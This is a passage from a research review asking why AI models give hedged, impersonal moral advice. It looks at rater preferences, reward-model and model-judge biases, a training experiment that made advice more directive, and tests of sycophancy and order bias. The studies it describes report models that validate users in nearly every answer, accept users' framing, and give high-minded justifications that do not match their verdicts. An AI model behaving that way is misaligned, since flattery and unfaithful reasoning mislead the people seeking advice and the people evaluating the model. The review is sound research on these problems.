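An experiment could separate the causes. Researchers would fine-tune two copies of one pretrained model on answers to the same moral questions. Both sets of answers would reach the same verdicts, but one would be blunt and the other soft. People would write both sets, to keep out the habits of earlier chatbots. Raters would then compare answers from a common pool. Half the raters, chosen at random, would get guidelines like OpenAI's or the instruction to flag preachiness, and the rest would be told only to pick the answer they thought better. Researchers would train each copy separately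 on each group's choices, producing four models, and keep the two copies from before preference training as baselines.

If the register came mainly from example answers, the models that started with soft examples would still write softly after preference training, whichever raters they learned from. If it came from written rules, the models would differ mainly by whether their raters had guidelines. If raters without guidelines pushed the model that started with blunt examples towards phrases like "it is completely understandable to feel torn", the most likely cause would be the raters' own taste.

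## Whether raters reward hedging or punish it

The theory that raters' taste explains the register assumes that raters like hedged answers at least as much as plain ones. Early evidence suggested that they like them less. Researchers at the time worried that language models sounded too confident, and Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, attributed this to raters' dislike of hedges. Later work found model judges that seem to favour hedges. Hardly any of this evidence comes from moral questions.

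### The early evidence

Zhou and colleagues put quiz questions to nine models that were publicly available in 2023. The models added a hedge or a booster to only about 5% of their answers to plain questions. When the prompt asked for reasoning or a statement of confidence, boosters appeared in 20% of answers and hedges in 14%, and 47% of the answers with boosters were wrong. The pretrained and fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 used more hedges than boosters, but the version with preference training used more boosters than hedges. This led them to look for the cause in preference data.

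An open reward model from OpenAssistant scored answers to questions of the form "What is the capital of X?". Each answer was only an opening, such as "I think it's", so the scores depended on wording alone. Plain openings averaged 4.03, boosted ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the 5.89 gap between plain and hedged openings implies that raters would choose the plain one 99.7% of the time.

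The pattern in raters' actual choices was much weaker. In four comparison datasets used to train this reward model, hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Boosters were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% against 2.72%), so raters didn't favor emphatic language either. When one text was plain and the other hedged, raters chose the hedged one 9% less often. If that means a split of 54.5 to 45.5, the implied score gap is about 0.18, roughly a thirtieth of the gap in the reward model. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because a hedge in these datasets was one phrase in a longer text. One of the four datasets is also synthetic, so not all the choices came from people.

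Plain wording can sound confident. In a separate experiment, participants saw the opening of an answer to a hard trivia question and decided whether to rely on it. They relied on plain openings nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on boosted ones, but on hedged openings only about 10% of the time. Readers would presumably take "You should help your friend on Saturday" as a confident verdict, even though it contains no booster. Raters with these preferences would push a model towards answering Tom directly, but without the "clearly".

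Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had already varied confidence experimentally in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. They asked five models for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and added instructions that raters couldn't see. One instruction was to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", and another was to be cautious and uncertain, as if unfamiliar with the topic. Two more were to use simple or complex language. Separate groups of crowdworkers rated each answer's quality, marked its errors, and scored its assertiveness and complexity. The researchers also checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves to estimate the true error rates.

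Crowdworkers missed many factual errors, more in assertive answers and fewer in cautious ones. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer. Cautious answers also received the lowest quality ratings. Across all answers, quality ratings correlated with assertiveness at 0.68 and with complexity at 0.53, although people may simply perceive good answers as more assertive.

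This experiment did not isolate the effect of hedging. Telling a model to write as if it didn't know the topic raised its refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, and the cautious answers also tended to be shorter. Hosking and colleagues excluded refusals from the error comparison, but the models still sounded far less informed than a friend who says "you should probably go." The complexity result may be more relevant to moral advice, because it suggests that raters give some credit for elaborate language, which is part of the institutional manner.

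### Reward models in 2026

The models in those experiments are now old, but Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found the same penalty in five reward models, including the leader on a standard leaderboard. (The OpenAssistant model was also among the five.) They took right and wrong answers to questions in mathematics, common sense and general knowledge, and put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of some of them. A reward model that is competent at the task should give scores in this order:

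r(right) ≥ r(right, hedged) ≥ r(wrong, hedged) ≥ r(wrong).

This matches OpenAI's ranking of confident and hedged answers, apart from the option of not answering. Contrary to that ranking, all five reward models tended to score plain wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. When the right answer was hedged, their accuracy in picking it over a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average.

Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, review earlier research of this kind and conclude that preference training amplifies overconfidence. They also counted hedges and boosters in four collections of example answers for fine-tuning. Boosters outnumbered hedges in three of them, though in most, ambiguous expressions outnumbered both. General-purpose example answers are so not an obvious source of hedging, although a company's examples for moral questions could still contain many hedges.

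### Model judges that favour hedges

The best evidence that preference labels can increase hedging comes from VLFeedback, a collection of questions about images in which a model judge, GPT-4V, rated the answers. In *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (November 2026), Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues compared preferred and rejected answers whose lengths differed by no more than 15%. The preferred answers contained 2,664 hedges and the rejected ones 1,794, a ratio of 1.48. The ratio was 1.85 for "appears to be" and 1.15 for "might be". When they chose the preferred answer by a measure of how well the image supported it, the ratio was only 1.02. The extra hedging therefore seems to come from GPT-4V's ratings and not from the pool of answers.

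Liang and colleagues then used direct preference optimisation to train a small model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, on GPT-4V's preferences. Its answers to three sets of test questions contained 2.3 times as many hedges as before. On one set, the share of answers with at least one hedge rose from 11% to 55%. The researchers counted total hedges, so longer answers could account for part of the rise. Still, the result fits the usual explanation of the register, in which training on raters' preferences increases hedging, although the rater here was a model rather than a person.

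They also tested three recent judges, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, on 96 answers. A set of rules changed phrases like "there is" to "there appears to be", added an opening such as "Based on the visual information in the image", and appended a sentence of filler. All three judges scored the altered answers higher, by an average of 0.17 to 0.20 points. The hedges always came with padding, so the padding may have raised the scores rather than the hedging.

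They may also have had a good reason to reward the hedges. The judges had flagged 56% to 64% of the original answers as describing something that wasn't in the image, and a hedge makes a false claim less wrong. Adding "perhaps" to "You should keep your promise" improves the advice only if there is real doubt about whether Tom should keep it.

### Vagueness, jargon and lists

An answer can be vague without hedging. Bharadwaj and colleagues count an answer as vague if it makes many broad claims instead of a few specific ones, as in a reply that exercise "supports health, and enhances well-being". An equivalent answer for Tom might be that honesty maintains trust and commitment strengthens friendship, which would sound confident but leave open what he should do on Saturday.

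Bharadwaj and colleagues' rewriting test covered five features (length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness), with 100 questions for each. Exaggerating a feature can change other things, such as polish, so they had a language model rewrite the exaggerated version into a new base version without the feature. They compared the two rewrites so any general effect of rewriting would be present in both.

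For pair i, let Δᵢ be the reward model's score for the exaggerated version minus its score for the base version. With N pairs, the two measures are

skew = (number of pairs with Δᵢ > 0) / N

miscalibration = (number of pairs where the reward model and the human majority prefer different versions) / N.

A reward model can have the same skew as human raters and still disagree with them on individual pairs. Suppose the model and the raters each favour the flattering version in half the pairs, but in opposite halves. Their skew is identical, but they disagree on every pair, so miscalibration is 100%. For sycophancy, the reward models' skew was close to the human figure, yet they disagreed with the human majority on 40.6% of pairs. For vagueness and jargon, they disagreed on more than 50%, which is worse than choosing at random.

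On average, people were slightly less likely to choose responses with the five features (a correlation of −0.12), while a strong reward model was more likely to choose them (+0.36).

This could come from the reward models' training data. In the 2,500 comparisons where raters favoured structured answers 65.5% of the time, when only one answer contained jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. In ordinary data, the answer with jargon may well be better informed, so a reward model can learn to treat jargon as a sign of quality. When researchers hold the information constant and change only the jargon, people no longer have that reason to prefer it.

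To repair the reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, such as vagueness or jargon, and had GPT-4o add an exaggerated form of it to the rejected answer. They then retrained the reward models on the new pairs, with the original chosen answer still marked as better. Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average difference between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10 percentage points. Miscalibration fell by 22.8 points on vagueness and 17.1 on jargon, but rose slightly on lists and sycophancy, where the repair overcorrected. Scores on a general test of reward models barely changed.

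Fein and colleagues corrected how reward models score hedging with a method that takes less compute. They averaged a reward model's internal activations separately for hedged and plain answers, took the difference between the averages as a direction, and removed that direction from the activations before the model scored an answer. The reward models then tended to prefer plain answers to questions they could judge correctly and hedged answers to those they couldn't.

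Both methods would be harder to apply to moral advice. The first would require a developer to treat the vaguer answer as always worse. That is reasonable for technical questions, but a general answer may be right when someone seeking moral advice has left out important details. The second looks good because researchers can check whether the reward model could identify the correct answer, which they often can't do for a moral dilemma.

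### Impersonal answers

Raters do seem to favour some of the institutional manner. Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HUMT DUMT*, introduced HumT, a measure of how much a text sounds like a particular person talking. (Cheng and Yu also worked on ELEPHANT.) The measure uses GPT-2, an early language model, to compare the probability of a text after "He said" or "She said" with its probability after "It said":

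HumT = log [P(he or she said the text) / P(it said the text)].

A greeting like "Hello!" scores above zero, and computer code scores below zero. Text that uses "I" or warm language tends to score higher.

In all five preference datasets that Cheng and colleagues examined, the preferred answers sounded less human on average. The gap was largest, at about 4%, in PRISM, whose conversations often involve values. In another dataset, answers about life advice sounded more human than answers about coding, but the preferred answers sounded less human within every topic. The only exception they found was greetings in PRISM, where the preferred answers sounded more human, but the difference was not statistically significant.

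One PRISM example is about whether trans women should compete in women's sports. The rejected answer begins, "I do not have a definitive view on this complex issue." The preferred answer begins by calling the debate complex. Neither opening takes a side, but the preferred one doesn't mention the speaker. One pair can't establish what raters generally prefer, but it shows how they could reward institutional prose without rewarding either a verdict or a hedge.

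The register's therapeutic tone fits poorly with this result, since raters preferred answers that were less warm as well as less personal. One participant in a follow-up study objected to an AI "implying that it's sorry since they do not feel things". People who need comfort may feel differently, and Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that preferences depend on context. The preference for impersonal answers also seems weak. When Cheng and colleagues trained a model to sound less human, raters preferred its answers 40% of the time and the original model's 36% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance.

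Asking raters why they chose an answer doesn't resolve much. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reports that raters told to focus on substance mentioned stylistic factors in only 5.9% of their written reasons, and takes this as a sign that the instructions worked. But *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 29,347 rated answers from PRISM and found that people's stated reasons matched the qualities they perceived in an answer better than they matched its measurable features. A rater drawn to an answer by its numbered list may sincerely write that the answer was more helpful.

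About 61% of the conversations in that analysis were about the participant's values or a controversial topic, so it is one of the large sources closest to moral advice. Chen and colleagues found that length, formatting and refusal language were at least as strongly associated with ratings as features meant to measure what participants had been asked about, such as factuality and safety. Participants' general priorities didn't predict how much weight they gave to length, but specific requests for shorter or longer answers did. A developer would therefore probably learn little about whether people like hedged advice by asking how much they value balance or safety.

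### Raters who change their minds

Some raters may have no settled preference on value questions. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found 683 pairs of ratings in PRISM in which the same person had rated nearly the same item twice. In 136 of those pairs, the two scores were at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person rated a neutral reply to "Is Kanye a good role model?" 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that the reply can look either balanced or evasive, depending on which the rater notices. If so, this person apparently held, at different times, much the same two views that divide the register's critics and defenders.

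But raters could be just as erratic about trivial exchanges. Another rater gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100.

In a second collection, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful various requests to a chatbot were on a scale from 0 to 100. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the less consistent raters, the majority view of whether a request was harmful flipped for 18.6% of requests. The more consistent raters gave ratings 13.2 points higher on average, and Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent ratings are biased towards permissiveness. A simpler explanation is that random answers average about 50, which pulls the mean down if most of the requests deserve a higher rating.

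These raters judged the harm in requests, not the wording of answers, so 18.6% is not an estimate of how often a preference about hedging would flip. Purely random choices by raters would weaken such a preference without reversing it. If raters favour plain answers 60% of the time but choose at random on a third of the questions, the recorded rate is still about 57%. The more serious problem is that a rater with no settled view may choose based on whatever is most noticeable, such as the layout.

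### Three ways to reconcile the findings

| Who judged | Material | Result for hedged or cautious answers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly people | Summaries, web answers, chats | Chosen slightly less often | Zhou and colleagues |
| People | Summaries, product descriptions, guides | Lowest quality ratings | Hosking and colleagues |
| Reward models | Trivia, mathematics, general knowledge | Lower scores | Zhou and colleagues; Fein and colleagues |
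| Model judges | Answers about images | Preferred, or scored higher | Liang and colleagues |

A hedge may mean something different in moral advice than in a factual answer. When someone asks for the capital of Mauritania, "I think it's Nouakchott" signals that the answer could be wrong. "I think you should keep your promise" may express no doubt, since people also hedge to be polite, as Ulmer and colleagues note. Raters could therefore punish hedges in factual answers and welcome them in moral ones.

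The behaviour of finished models is at least compatible with this. The models Zhou and colleagues tested rarely hedged on trivia, while the models in van Nuenen's study hedged relationship advice more than forum commenters did. A general preference among raters for or against hedging would be unlikely to produce both patterns. But a written rule that asks for balance on moral questions could also produce them, whatever raters prefer.

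This explanation also can't account for VLFeedback, where GPT-4V favoured hedged answers to a factual question, whether a bench in a photograph was empty. Direct evidence for it is missing too, because none of these experiments isolated raters' reactions to hedges in moral advice. Readers in Isley and colleagues' experiment preferred receptive versions of blunt human comments, but those rewrites also added acknowledgement and removed hostility.

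The table is consistent with human raters mildly disliking hedges and language model judges favouring them. Bharadwaj and colleagues found similar differences between people and models over flattery and vagueness. Their model judges preferred the flattering version of an answer about 75% to 85% of the time, while people preferred it about half the time. If model judges also favour hedges in moral advice, that advice could become more hedged as developers replace human raters with models.

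The weakness of this explanation is that people and model judges never rated the same hedged answers. The judges saw image descriptions, many of them wrong, and the people saw mostly text. None of the judges rated hedged moral advice.

A reward model can exaggerate its raters' preferences or reverse them. The gap between Zhou and colleagues' human figures and their reward-model scores looks like exaggeration, and the correlations of −0.12 and +0.36 look like a reversal. A reward model's bias can also change direction when developers alter its training data. Fein and colleagues found that the old OpenAssistant model favoured long answers, while several newer models, whose developers had curated the data to remove that bias, penalised long correct answers.

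Training a reward model hard against overconfidence could make it reward needless hedges. This is speculation, because the reward models that researchers have tested on hedging all penalise it. The tests used questions with factual or mathematical answers, so how these models score hedged moral advice is unknown.

It seems unlikely that a general preference for hedging among human raters produced hedged moral advice. Model judges and written rules seem more likely sources, unless raters' preferences are different on moral questions. Human raters are a more plausible source of the lists and impersonal tone than of the hedging.

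### A comparison that would decide

The missing experiment would take fairly little compute, because it requires training only a reward model, not a chatbot. Researchers would collect factual questions with known answers and moral questions on which nearly everyone agrees, such as whether to fake an illness to get out of a promise. For each question, they would write a right answer and a wrong one, each in plain, hedged and boosted versions. For Tom, the right answers would be "You should help on Saturday", "You should probably help on Saturday" and "You should definitely help on Saturday". They would keep warmth, layout and length as constant as possible.

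In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) provide a template for analysing the results. They wrote right and wrong answers to the same questions in three styles (concise, detailed, and detailed with formatting) and arranged the comparisons in a three-by-three grid, plotting the right answer's style against the wrong answer's. When the wrong answer had the more elaborate style, even a leading reward model picked the right one only 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. A similar grid for moral advice would show whether hedging can make a bad verdict beat a good one. Comparing answers with the same verdict would isolate the preference for hedged or unhedged wording.

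The researchers would need to confirm that only the intended words had changed. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva have published suitable lists of hedges and boosters. They ignore a match that comes shortly after a negation, so "not clearly" doesn't count as a booster. But their hedge list includes "may", which can also express permission, so human readers would have to check the answers too.

People with no guidelines, several model judges, and a reward model would then judge the same pairs, with the reward model trained on half of the people's choices and tested on the other half. The researchers would need about 970 independent judgements for each kind of question to have an 80% chance of detecting a split as small as 54.5 to 45.5. In practice they would need more, because one person's judgements are correlated. Showing some pairs to the same people again a few weeks later would reveal how many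 of them had a stable preference.

If the difference between facts and values is what matters, people should penalise hedges in the factual answers but not in the moral ones. If the kind of judge matters, the models should rate hedged answers higher on questions where people don't. If the reward model distorts what it learned, its preference should be much stronger than that of the people it learned from, or the opposite. And if all three groups prefer plain moral advice, the hedging in finished models must come from elsewhere, most likely the rules and example answers companies write for moral questions.

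## Whether changing the register changes the moral judgement

If some preference judgements push a model towards hedging, others should be able to push it towards directness. That might satisfy critics who want plainer answers, but a model can learn to write "you must" more often without getting better at working out what people must do. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a small model at Google DeepMind by rewarding good arguments, on the premise that a model that argues well is more likely to judge well. The training made the model's moral advice much more direct, and they then tested whether its judgement had improved too.

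### Training a model to argue

The researchers wanted dilemmas that allowed no easy compromise, so they had a larger model, Gemma-4 31B, find 185 candidates in *Les Misérables*, *Pride and Prejudice*, *Moby-Dick* and *Crime and Punishment*. The model also turned each one into logical statements of the facts, P, and two duties, D₁ and D₂. A logic solver then checked that P was consistent with either duty alone but not with both together, and 156 dilemmas passed. This check can't show whether one duty plainly outweighs the other, so Tom's choice would probably pass if someone encoded the concert as a duty to himself.

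Gemma-4 4B was trained on 780 prompts, which presented each dilemma under five ethical frameworks (Kantian, utilitarian, virtue ethics, care ethics and social contract). For each prompt, the model wrote eight answers, each after private reasoning that the training did not directly reward. The same model then compared all 28 pairs of answers in both orders. Its instructions listed 15 aspects of argument quality, such as whether the premises support the conclusion and whether the argument answers foreseeable objections. Only its overall preference counted towards the reward, and a preference that changed with the order counted as a tie.

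Bradley-Terry has no room for ties, so the researchers used an extension of it, the Rao-Kupper model:

P(A beats B) = exp(s_A) / (exp(s_A) + ν exp(s_B)).

Here s is an argument's strength, and ν is a number above 1 that leaves some probability for a tie. If ν were 1.5, two equally strong answers would each win 40% of the time and tie the other 20%. To discourage padding, the reward also included a length penalty:

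reward = s − 0.3 × (answer's length − average length of the eight) / (standard deviation of the eight lengths).

Training then favoured answers whose reward beat the average of the other seven.

These results depend on the judge, so the researchers tested it on 15,000 pairs of arguments that people had written and other people had scored. When the judge chose the same argument in both orders, it agreed with the human scores 78.5% of the time, rising to 93.3% where the human preference was strongest. But it reached no stable choice on a third of the pairs. The 31B model was slightly more accurate, at 80.4%, and left only 10.7% of pairs unresolved. No one rated the arguments that the small model wrote during training, so the judge's accuracy on those is untested.

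### What the reward did to the prose

The model went through the dilemmas twice, and the researchers compared the two sets of answers. In the second set, its use of "must" and "should" rose by 1.01 standard deviations, and the reward favoured these words more than any other measured feature of style. It used "because", "though" and "even if" less often. In an early answer, the model argued that a person has unconditional worth because they can give themselves the moral law. In a later answer to the same dilemma, it asserted that "we must move beyond sentimentality".

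Much of the rise in "must" and "should" comes from longer answers. The average answer grew from 780 words to 1,078 over training, because the length penalty compares each answer only with the other seven and so can't stop all eight from growing together. Adjusted for length, the rise is 0.26 standard deviations. "Can", "may" and "might" became more frequent too, which De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues take as a sign that the model grew more prescriptive without becoming dogmatic. Longer answers could also explain some of this increase.

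Most features of the model's style changed in the same direction under all five ethical frameworks, and Kantian vocabulary declined in answers to Kantian prompts, so the model did not adopt a particular ethical doctrine. The style didn't come from Victor Hugo either, since a second run on invented dilemmas produced most of the same changes.

Whether training makes advice more hedged or more directive therefore seems to depend on what developers reward. When Liang and colleagues trained a model on GPT-4V's preferences, its hedges more than doubled. Gemma's preferences made advice more directive, so replacing human raters with model judges need not make moral advice more hedged. The choice of judge model and the instructions it is given probably matter a good deal.

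This comparison is loose, because one experiment used descriptions of images and the other used moral arguments. The DeepMind prompt also asked for "a clear, principled, and justified recommendation", and an argument for a recommendation will naturally contain "must" and "should". A better test would keep the dilemmas and the prompt but tell the judge to reward something else, such as fairness to both sides. The researchers didn't try this. They also never used a separate judge for training, so they can't say whether the register comes from rewarding arguments in general or from using the same model to judge its own outputs.

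### What happened to the verdicts

The researchers then tested the model on material it hadn't trained on. In MoralChoice, the model chooses between two actions, and the researchers checked whether its choice changed when they swapped the order of the actions. ELEPHANT supplied 1,391 everyday requests for advice. In MORABLES, the model picks the moral of a fable from five options. For comparison, the researchers also tested the untrained model with four chosen example answers in its prompt.

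| | Before training | After training | Untrained, with four examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict depends on order (ambiguous dilemmas) | 14.3% | 6.6% | 2.1% |
| Indirect advice | 25.5% | 6.2% | 0.1% |
| Validates the user | 98.1% | 97.6% | 3.7% |
| Sides with whichever party tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% | 26.8% |
| Accepts the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% | 29.0% |
| Picks the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% | no comparable run |

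After training, the model gave more direct advice and its verdicts depended less on order. But it sided with both parties to a conflict about as often as before, accepted the user's framing slightly more often, and did slightly worse on the fables, dropping 3.1 points. Picking a fable's moral is very different from advising someone about a marriage, so this drop is weak evidence that the advice got worse, though it does count against the idea that the model's moral judgement improved.

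The model scored its own answers for indirectness, validation and framing. When the 31B model rescored them, its scores also showed less indirectness, more acceptance of the user's framing and almost no change in validation. But its figures for acceptance of the framing, 54.3% before training and 58.6% after, were far from the first model's. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues acknowledge that, with such a large gap between the judges, only the direction of the change means much. The results for order, siding with both parties and the fables didn't need a judge. The researchers trained only one small model and ran each version of the training once, though the two variant runs also made verdicts steadier without reducing sycophancy.

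The validation row shows that a model can become blunter without becoming less warm. Indirect advice fell by three-quarters, but the model still affirmed users in nearly every answer. A developer who trains a model to stop hedging may get one that opens with "it is completely understandable to feel torn" and then tells Tom what he must do.

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest why a decisive model might also be pliable. A model rewarded for reaching verdicts needs premises, and the easiest ones to find are in the user's message. If Tom mentions that his friend "won't really mind", such a model might treat that as fact and firmly tell him to go to the concert. The researchers haven't tested whether models accept the user's framing more often as they become more decisive during training, but the results with examples fit the idea. Four examples chosen to counter sycophancy made the untrained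 model more direct than training did, and nearly six times as likely to accept the user's framing as it had been without them. They also made it side with both parties less often. Four random examples made it almost as direct but didn't have that effect. A few examples are evidently enough to make a model more direct, but whether its judgement also improves depends on what else it learns from them.

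### Steadier or only more decisive

The fall in order-dependent verdicts looks like a real gain in judgement, but it may only mean that the model hesitates less. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, offers a formula that separates the two. Let θ be how strongly a model leans towards an option when it rates the options on a scale, m the pull of something irrelevant such as the order, and s how hesitantly the model turns its leaning into a choice. The probability that it chooses the option is

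1 / (1 + exp(−(θ ± m)/s)),

with a plus when the order helps that option and a minus when it hurts. Suppose θ is 0.2 and m is 0.1. If s is 0.5, asking once in each order gives two different verdicts about 49% of the time. If s is 0.05, the rate drops to about 12%, even though the order pulls exactly as hard as before.

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues did not separate the model's bias from its hesitancy, so training could have reduced either or both. One result suggests that training didn't remove the bias in general. When the trained model judged pairs of human arguments, its preference changed with their order in 38.5% of cases, up from 29.9% before training.

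Huang found similar problems in leading models. The study put 20 dilemmas to ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, about 1.35 million times in all, and every configuration showed some bias towards a word, position, label or type of verdict. The usual check is to ask a question and its opposite and see whether the answers match, but a model can look consistent on a test that doesn't vary whatever sways it. GPT-5.6-Luna did well on the usual check, yet a fuller design that also varied labels and order found a pull towards affirmative verdicts of 0.42 on a scale where 1 is the maximum.

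Huang also asked the models to state a decision in their own words. They committed to one course of action in 97.5% of answers, and these decisions agreed well with the ratings they gave on a scale. So most of these models can give a plain verdict in prose when asked.

The order of two options probably matters little outside the laboratory, because few people asking for advice present a numbered choice. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested changes that real users do make. Trivial edits to a forum post changed 7.5% of verdicts, no more than asking the same question again did. Retelling the story from another point of view changed 24.3%. When the researchers removed the verdict labels and let the models answer freely, 55% changed, and the share of answers that blamed only the asker fell from 38.2% to 9.2%. Some of that 55% must be noise, because another model had to infer a verdict from each free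 answer, and two human readers agreed on the category only 66% of the time. Models built to reason at length before answering were not clearly more consistent.

Retelling a post in the third person changed 27.3% of verdicts and made the explanations sound more confident. The wording of the explanations changed by less than one word in a thousand, but the change came from how the story was told, since the conflict stayed the same. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) cites evidence that order and wording also shift human moral judgements, and leaves open whether the effects are larger in models.

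### Whether hedging reveals a weak argument

Hedged prose could be a sign of bad judgement, even if writing directly doesn't prove that the judgement is good. Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026) found some support for this in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*. They asked nine models for verdicts on 200 ambiguous dilemmas, identified the type of argument each model used, and asked it the standard critical questions for that type. Two model judges then scored the replies. Replies whose claims gave too little support for the conclusion contained about 13 epistemic modals per thousand words, compared with about 9 in the rest.

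The scoring makes this hard to interpret because it penalises a model for narrowing its claim under questioning, even when the question warrants a concession. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed at least one criterion in 54.8% of its scorings (each is one judge's marks for one defence), apparently in large part because it qualified its claims. GPT-5.4 failed at least one in 1% of its scorings. Yet an adviser who tells Tom to keep his promise, then hears that the friend has plenty of other helpers, should soften the advice a little. Henselmans and colleagues accept that concessions can be legitimate when an adviser is answering to a real person. They didn't remove the hedges and rescore the same arguments, so the hedges may accompany weak arguments without making them weaker.

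Lofty language is an equally poor guide to a model's moral judgement. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models six classic moral dilemmas. A model judge placed 86% of the answers in the top two stages of Lawrence Kohlberg's scale of moral development, which involve abstract principles such as universal rights. Only about 20% of human answers typically reach those stages. The stage hardly varied between dilemmas, and some models gave a high-minded justification for a choice that fitted a lower stage. Kasat and colleagues call this "moral ventriloquism" and attribute it to alignment training. That remains a hypothesis, because the study seems to have included no purely pretrained model for comparison.

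An answer can also make a model look worse at moral reasoning than it is. *MoReBench* (2025) scores answers to dilemmas against criteria written by moral philosophers, and three leading models scored between 68% and 72% on a sample of 100 cases. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, asked the same models to write the criteria themselves, and the models' lists covered 84% to 89% of the philosophers' criteria. The models could apparently identify many considerations they had left out of their answers. But lists from much smaller models covered 81% to 86%, so the task may reward long lists more than moral insight.

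Most of these studies don't test whether a model's stated reasons have anything to do with its verdict. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that they do. Turning on extended reasoning changed between 1% and 9% of verdicts in five leading models, but more often changed the ethical framework the model named as its basis. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) surveyed 69 evaluations of moral competence and found that 75% compared verdicts with some reference answer and 41% tested consistency. None investigated whether the justifications were the actual basis for the verdicts. Snoswell and colleagues would instead ask whether a model's verdicts fall within a reasonable range, whether it has adequate reasons for them, whether it treats similar cases alike, and whether its mistakes are reasonable.

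The DeepMind experiment covers only part of that list, but researchers could extend it fairly easily. They could note the main reason the model gives for each verdict, before and after training, and then change the fact behind that reason. If the model tells Tom that he must help because his friend is relying on him, they would add that she has since hired a removal firm and told him not to worry. A model whose reasons support its verdicts should at least reconsider. If the trained version still answers "you must" more often than the untrained one, training has made the model more decisive but worsened its judgement.

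## Whether people rate AI moral advice for its wording or its content

In several experiments, people who didn't know who had written a piece of moral reasoning or advice rated a model's version at least as highly as a human's. If they did so because of the wording, raters in preference training would probably reward the same wording, regardless of the advice's quality. But readers could also prefer an answer because its reasons are better or because it reaches the verdict they already favoured. A reader who likes the longer reply to Tom may be persuaded by the point about the friend's difficulty in getting a replacement, may enjoy phrases like "honouring the original arrangement", or may already think that keeping a promise matters more than going to a concert.

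### GPT-4 against undergraduates

Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, gave US adults ten pairs of short passages, each explaining why an act was or wasn't wrong. In each pair, a student in an introductory philosophy course had written one passage and GPT-4 had written the other. The researchers picked the best student passages from a class of 68 but used GPT-4's first answer every time. Of the 299 people who completed the survey, 286 passed its checks. They answered ten questions about each pair, such as which passage they agreed with more and which author seemed more intelligent, and could say they had no preference. Only seven of them suspected at this stage that a machine had written anything.

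Participants favoured GPT-4 on seven of the ten questions. On average, they chose GPT-4 as the more intelligent author in about three more pairs than they chose the student, and agreed with GPT-4 in about two more. They saw no reliable difference in compassion, emotion or bias. Aharoni and colleagues call the overall effect large (r = 0.64), but that statistic mostly reflects how consistently participants favoured GPT-4. The median preference for GPT-4 was only 1.4 pairs out of ten.

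The researchers had removed some differences in wording. They told GPT-4 to answer directly in no more than 600 characters, corrected the grammar in both sets of answers, and deleted phrases like "In my opinion", which had opened almost every GPT-4 answer. Because this removed the model's most conspicuous hedge, the comparison can't show whether people like hedging. GPT-4's passages were still longer, averaging 405 characters against 324, and kept much of the institutional manner. The student wrote that a man who held up a passer-by for drug money "hurt an innocent man", while GPT-4 wrote of "a violation of the passerby's right to safety and personal autonomy".

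GPT-4's answer was also more careful. The student called the victim hard-working, which the scenario doesn't mention. A reader could prefer GPT-4's passage for its reasons or its wording, but is unlikely to prefer it for its verdict, since both passages condemn the robbery. Agreement with GPT-4's verdicts probably doesn't explain the overall results either. The preference for GPT-4 was stronger for harmful acts like this one than for breaches of convention, such as eating with one's fingers in a restaurant, even though people can more easily disagree about table manners than about armed robbery.

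The researchers then told participants that a computer had written one passage in each pair and asked them to identify it. Between 58% and 82% of participants answered correctly, depending on the pair, and 80% were right more than half the time. When asked how the passages had differed, 70% mentioned word choice, 70% mentioned length, and 58% mentioned how emotional the explanation was. Participants could therefore notice the register when they looked for it, but this doesn't show that it had affected their earlier ratings. Aharoni and colleagues suspect that the quality of GPT-4's answers may have helped participants identify them. A published reply states the opposing view in its title, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025).

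Asking people to rate the reasoning separately doesn't solve the problem. Hosking and colleagues found that crowdworkers miss more factual errors in assertive answers, so a rating of how rational a passage is may partly measure its tone. Aharoni and colleagues accept that people infer the quality of a message from its words, and suggest replacing the prose with illustrations, but people's taste in drawings would presumably affect their ratings too.

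### GPT-4 and GPT-4o against a professional ethicist

Undergraduates are fairly easy to outperform. Two other research groups chose a harder comparison, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the New York Times advice column "The Ethicist".

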